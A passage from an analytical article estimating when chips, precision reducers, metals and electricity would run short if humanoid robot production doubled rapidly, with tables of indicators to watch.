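|---|---|---|
| 0.4 kW (Binder's central figure) | 4.5 GW | After 5.7 years |
| 4 kW | 45 GW | After 1.1 years |
| 40 kW | 450 GW | At once, by a factor of nearly six |

With Binder's central figure, chips would run short later than copper or steel. At a hundred times that figure, either chips or reducers could run short first. The table also counts every advanced chip as available for robots, which is optimistic. Other AI work already takes most of them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman alone wants 52 GW a year by 2030.

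Better software could offset this. Todd estimates that the computing needed for a given AI task falls to about a third each year. If that continued for robots, their total demand for computing would fall even as their number doubled yearly. Chips therefore look more likely to limit the first robots, or the growth of AI itself, than a large robot economy later.

A robot's battery is small, so any chip inside it has to be efficient, which usually means an advanced one. Patel expects data centres, where one chip can serve many robots, to do most of the planning, with a simpler model on board to control movement. Older factories could also make less efficient chips if the work was valuable enough, though he thinks the loss in performance would be far larger than the difference in raw computing speed.

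### What prices, stockpiles and substitutes would change

As prices rose, robot makers could outbid other users for inputs. Binder values a round-the-clock robot's work at about $260,000 a year. If a humanoid has 30 reducers and each costs $1,000 more than it does now, about six more weeks of work would cover the extra $30,000. Higher prices would also restart idle plants. AI Frontiers expects underused factories to increase production, and perhaps to hire more human workers, while the boom lasts.

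Taking inputs from other users cannot delay any shortage date based on total supply, because the tables already assume that robots get everything. The shortages would come sooner if other users kept some of the supply. If they kept half, copper and steel would run short about one year earlier under yearly doubling. If they kept nine-tenths, both would be short immediately when the count includes industry.

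The row for new power plants differs because it leaves existing users all the electricity they have now. Outbidding those users could delay the shortage from four months towards 4.5 years. Idle panel factories and more coal plants could also double the yearly growth in generation, and power would then run short at about the same time as the metals. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether power or metal would run short first in the middle years. Power is the more likely long-term limit because of its slow payback.

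Stockpiles would delay a shortage only briefly. Once demand overtook supply, a stockpile equal to a full year of the world's supply of a material would cover the shortfall for about 17 months if robots doubled yearly, 11 months if they doubled every six months, and three and a half months if they doubled monthly. No known stockpile of precision reducers is close to that size, and nobody can store electricity on that scale except as fuel.

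Substitution matters most for magnets. Ferrite motors would remove rare earths from much of a humanoid while adding a few kilograms, so the date when magnets run short could easily change. A Chinese export ban could bring the shortage forward to the first day in the American zones. Replacing half the copper with aluminium delays a copper shortage by only one doubling. Reducing the robots' own power use barely lowers total demand once industry is included. If each robot drew 0.3 kilowatts, the figure Todd gives for Tesla's Optimus, 12 million robots and their workplaces would need 87 GW instead of 95.

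Precision parts are the most certain entry in the ranking, because they would still be far short even with higher prices, diversion from other uses and plausible stockpiles. Only a different kind of robot would change that. If the 12 million robots were vehicles, reducers would hardly matter, and under yearly doubling the copper in the vehicles would exceed supply after about five years. The metal in humanoids is also fairly certain not to be an early problem. Copper, steel and aluminium are too close to rank.

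### Figures to watch

Several of these quantities would show which view was right before robot output reached 12 million a year.

| Figure | Latest value | What would support yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Precision reducer output | Enough for 500,000 humanoids a year | More than doubling each year, several years in a row |
| EUV machines | About 70 a year | Over 200 a year within two years |
| Data-centre power for each working robot | 0.4 kW in Binder's model, with a very wide range | Measured use below about 1 kW, or falling quickly |
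| Growth in world electricity | About 110 GW of average power a year | Doubling within a year, and then doubling again |
| Waits for transformers and large gas turbines | Up to five or six years | Shorter waits while orders are rising |
| Decision to build a copper mine, to first output | About 2.3 years once the finance is in place | Closer to one year, with several mines under construction for each one operating |

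The EUV threshold comes from the Samsung engineer, who would see such a rise as evidence that the obstacles to manufacturing are mainly organisational. Reducer output should be the earliest indicator, because robot makers will need far more reducers well before they use a noticeable share of the world's copper or electricity. If useful humanoids arrived and reducer output still grew by only about a quarter a year, as Chinese sales of harmonic reducers do now, the scenarios' robot numbers would be unattainable for many years, however much metal and power was available.
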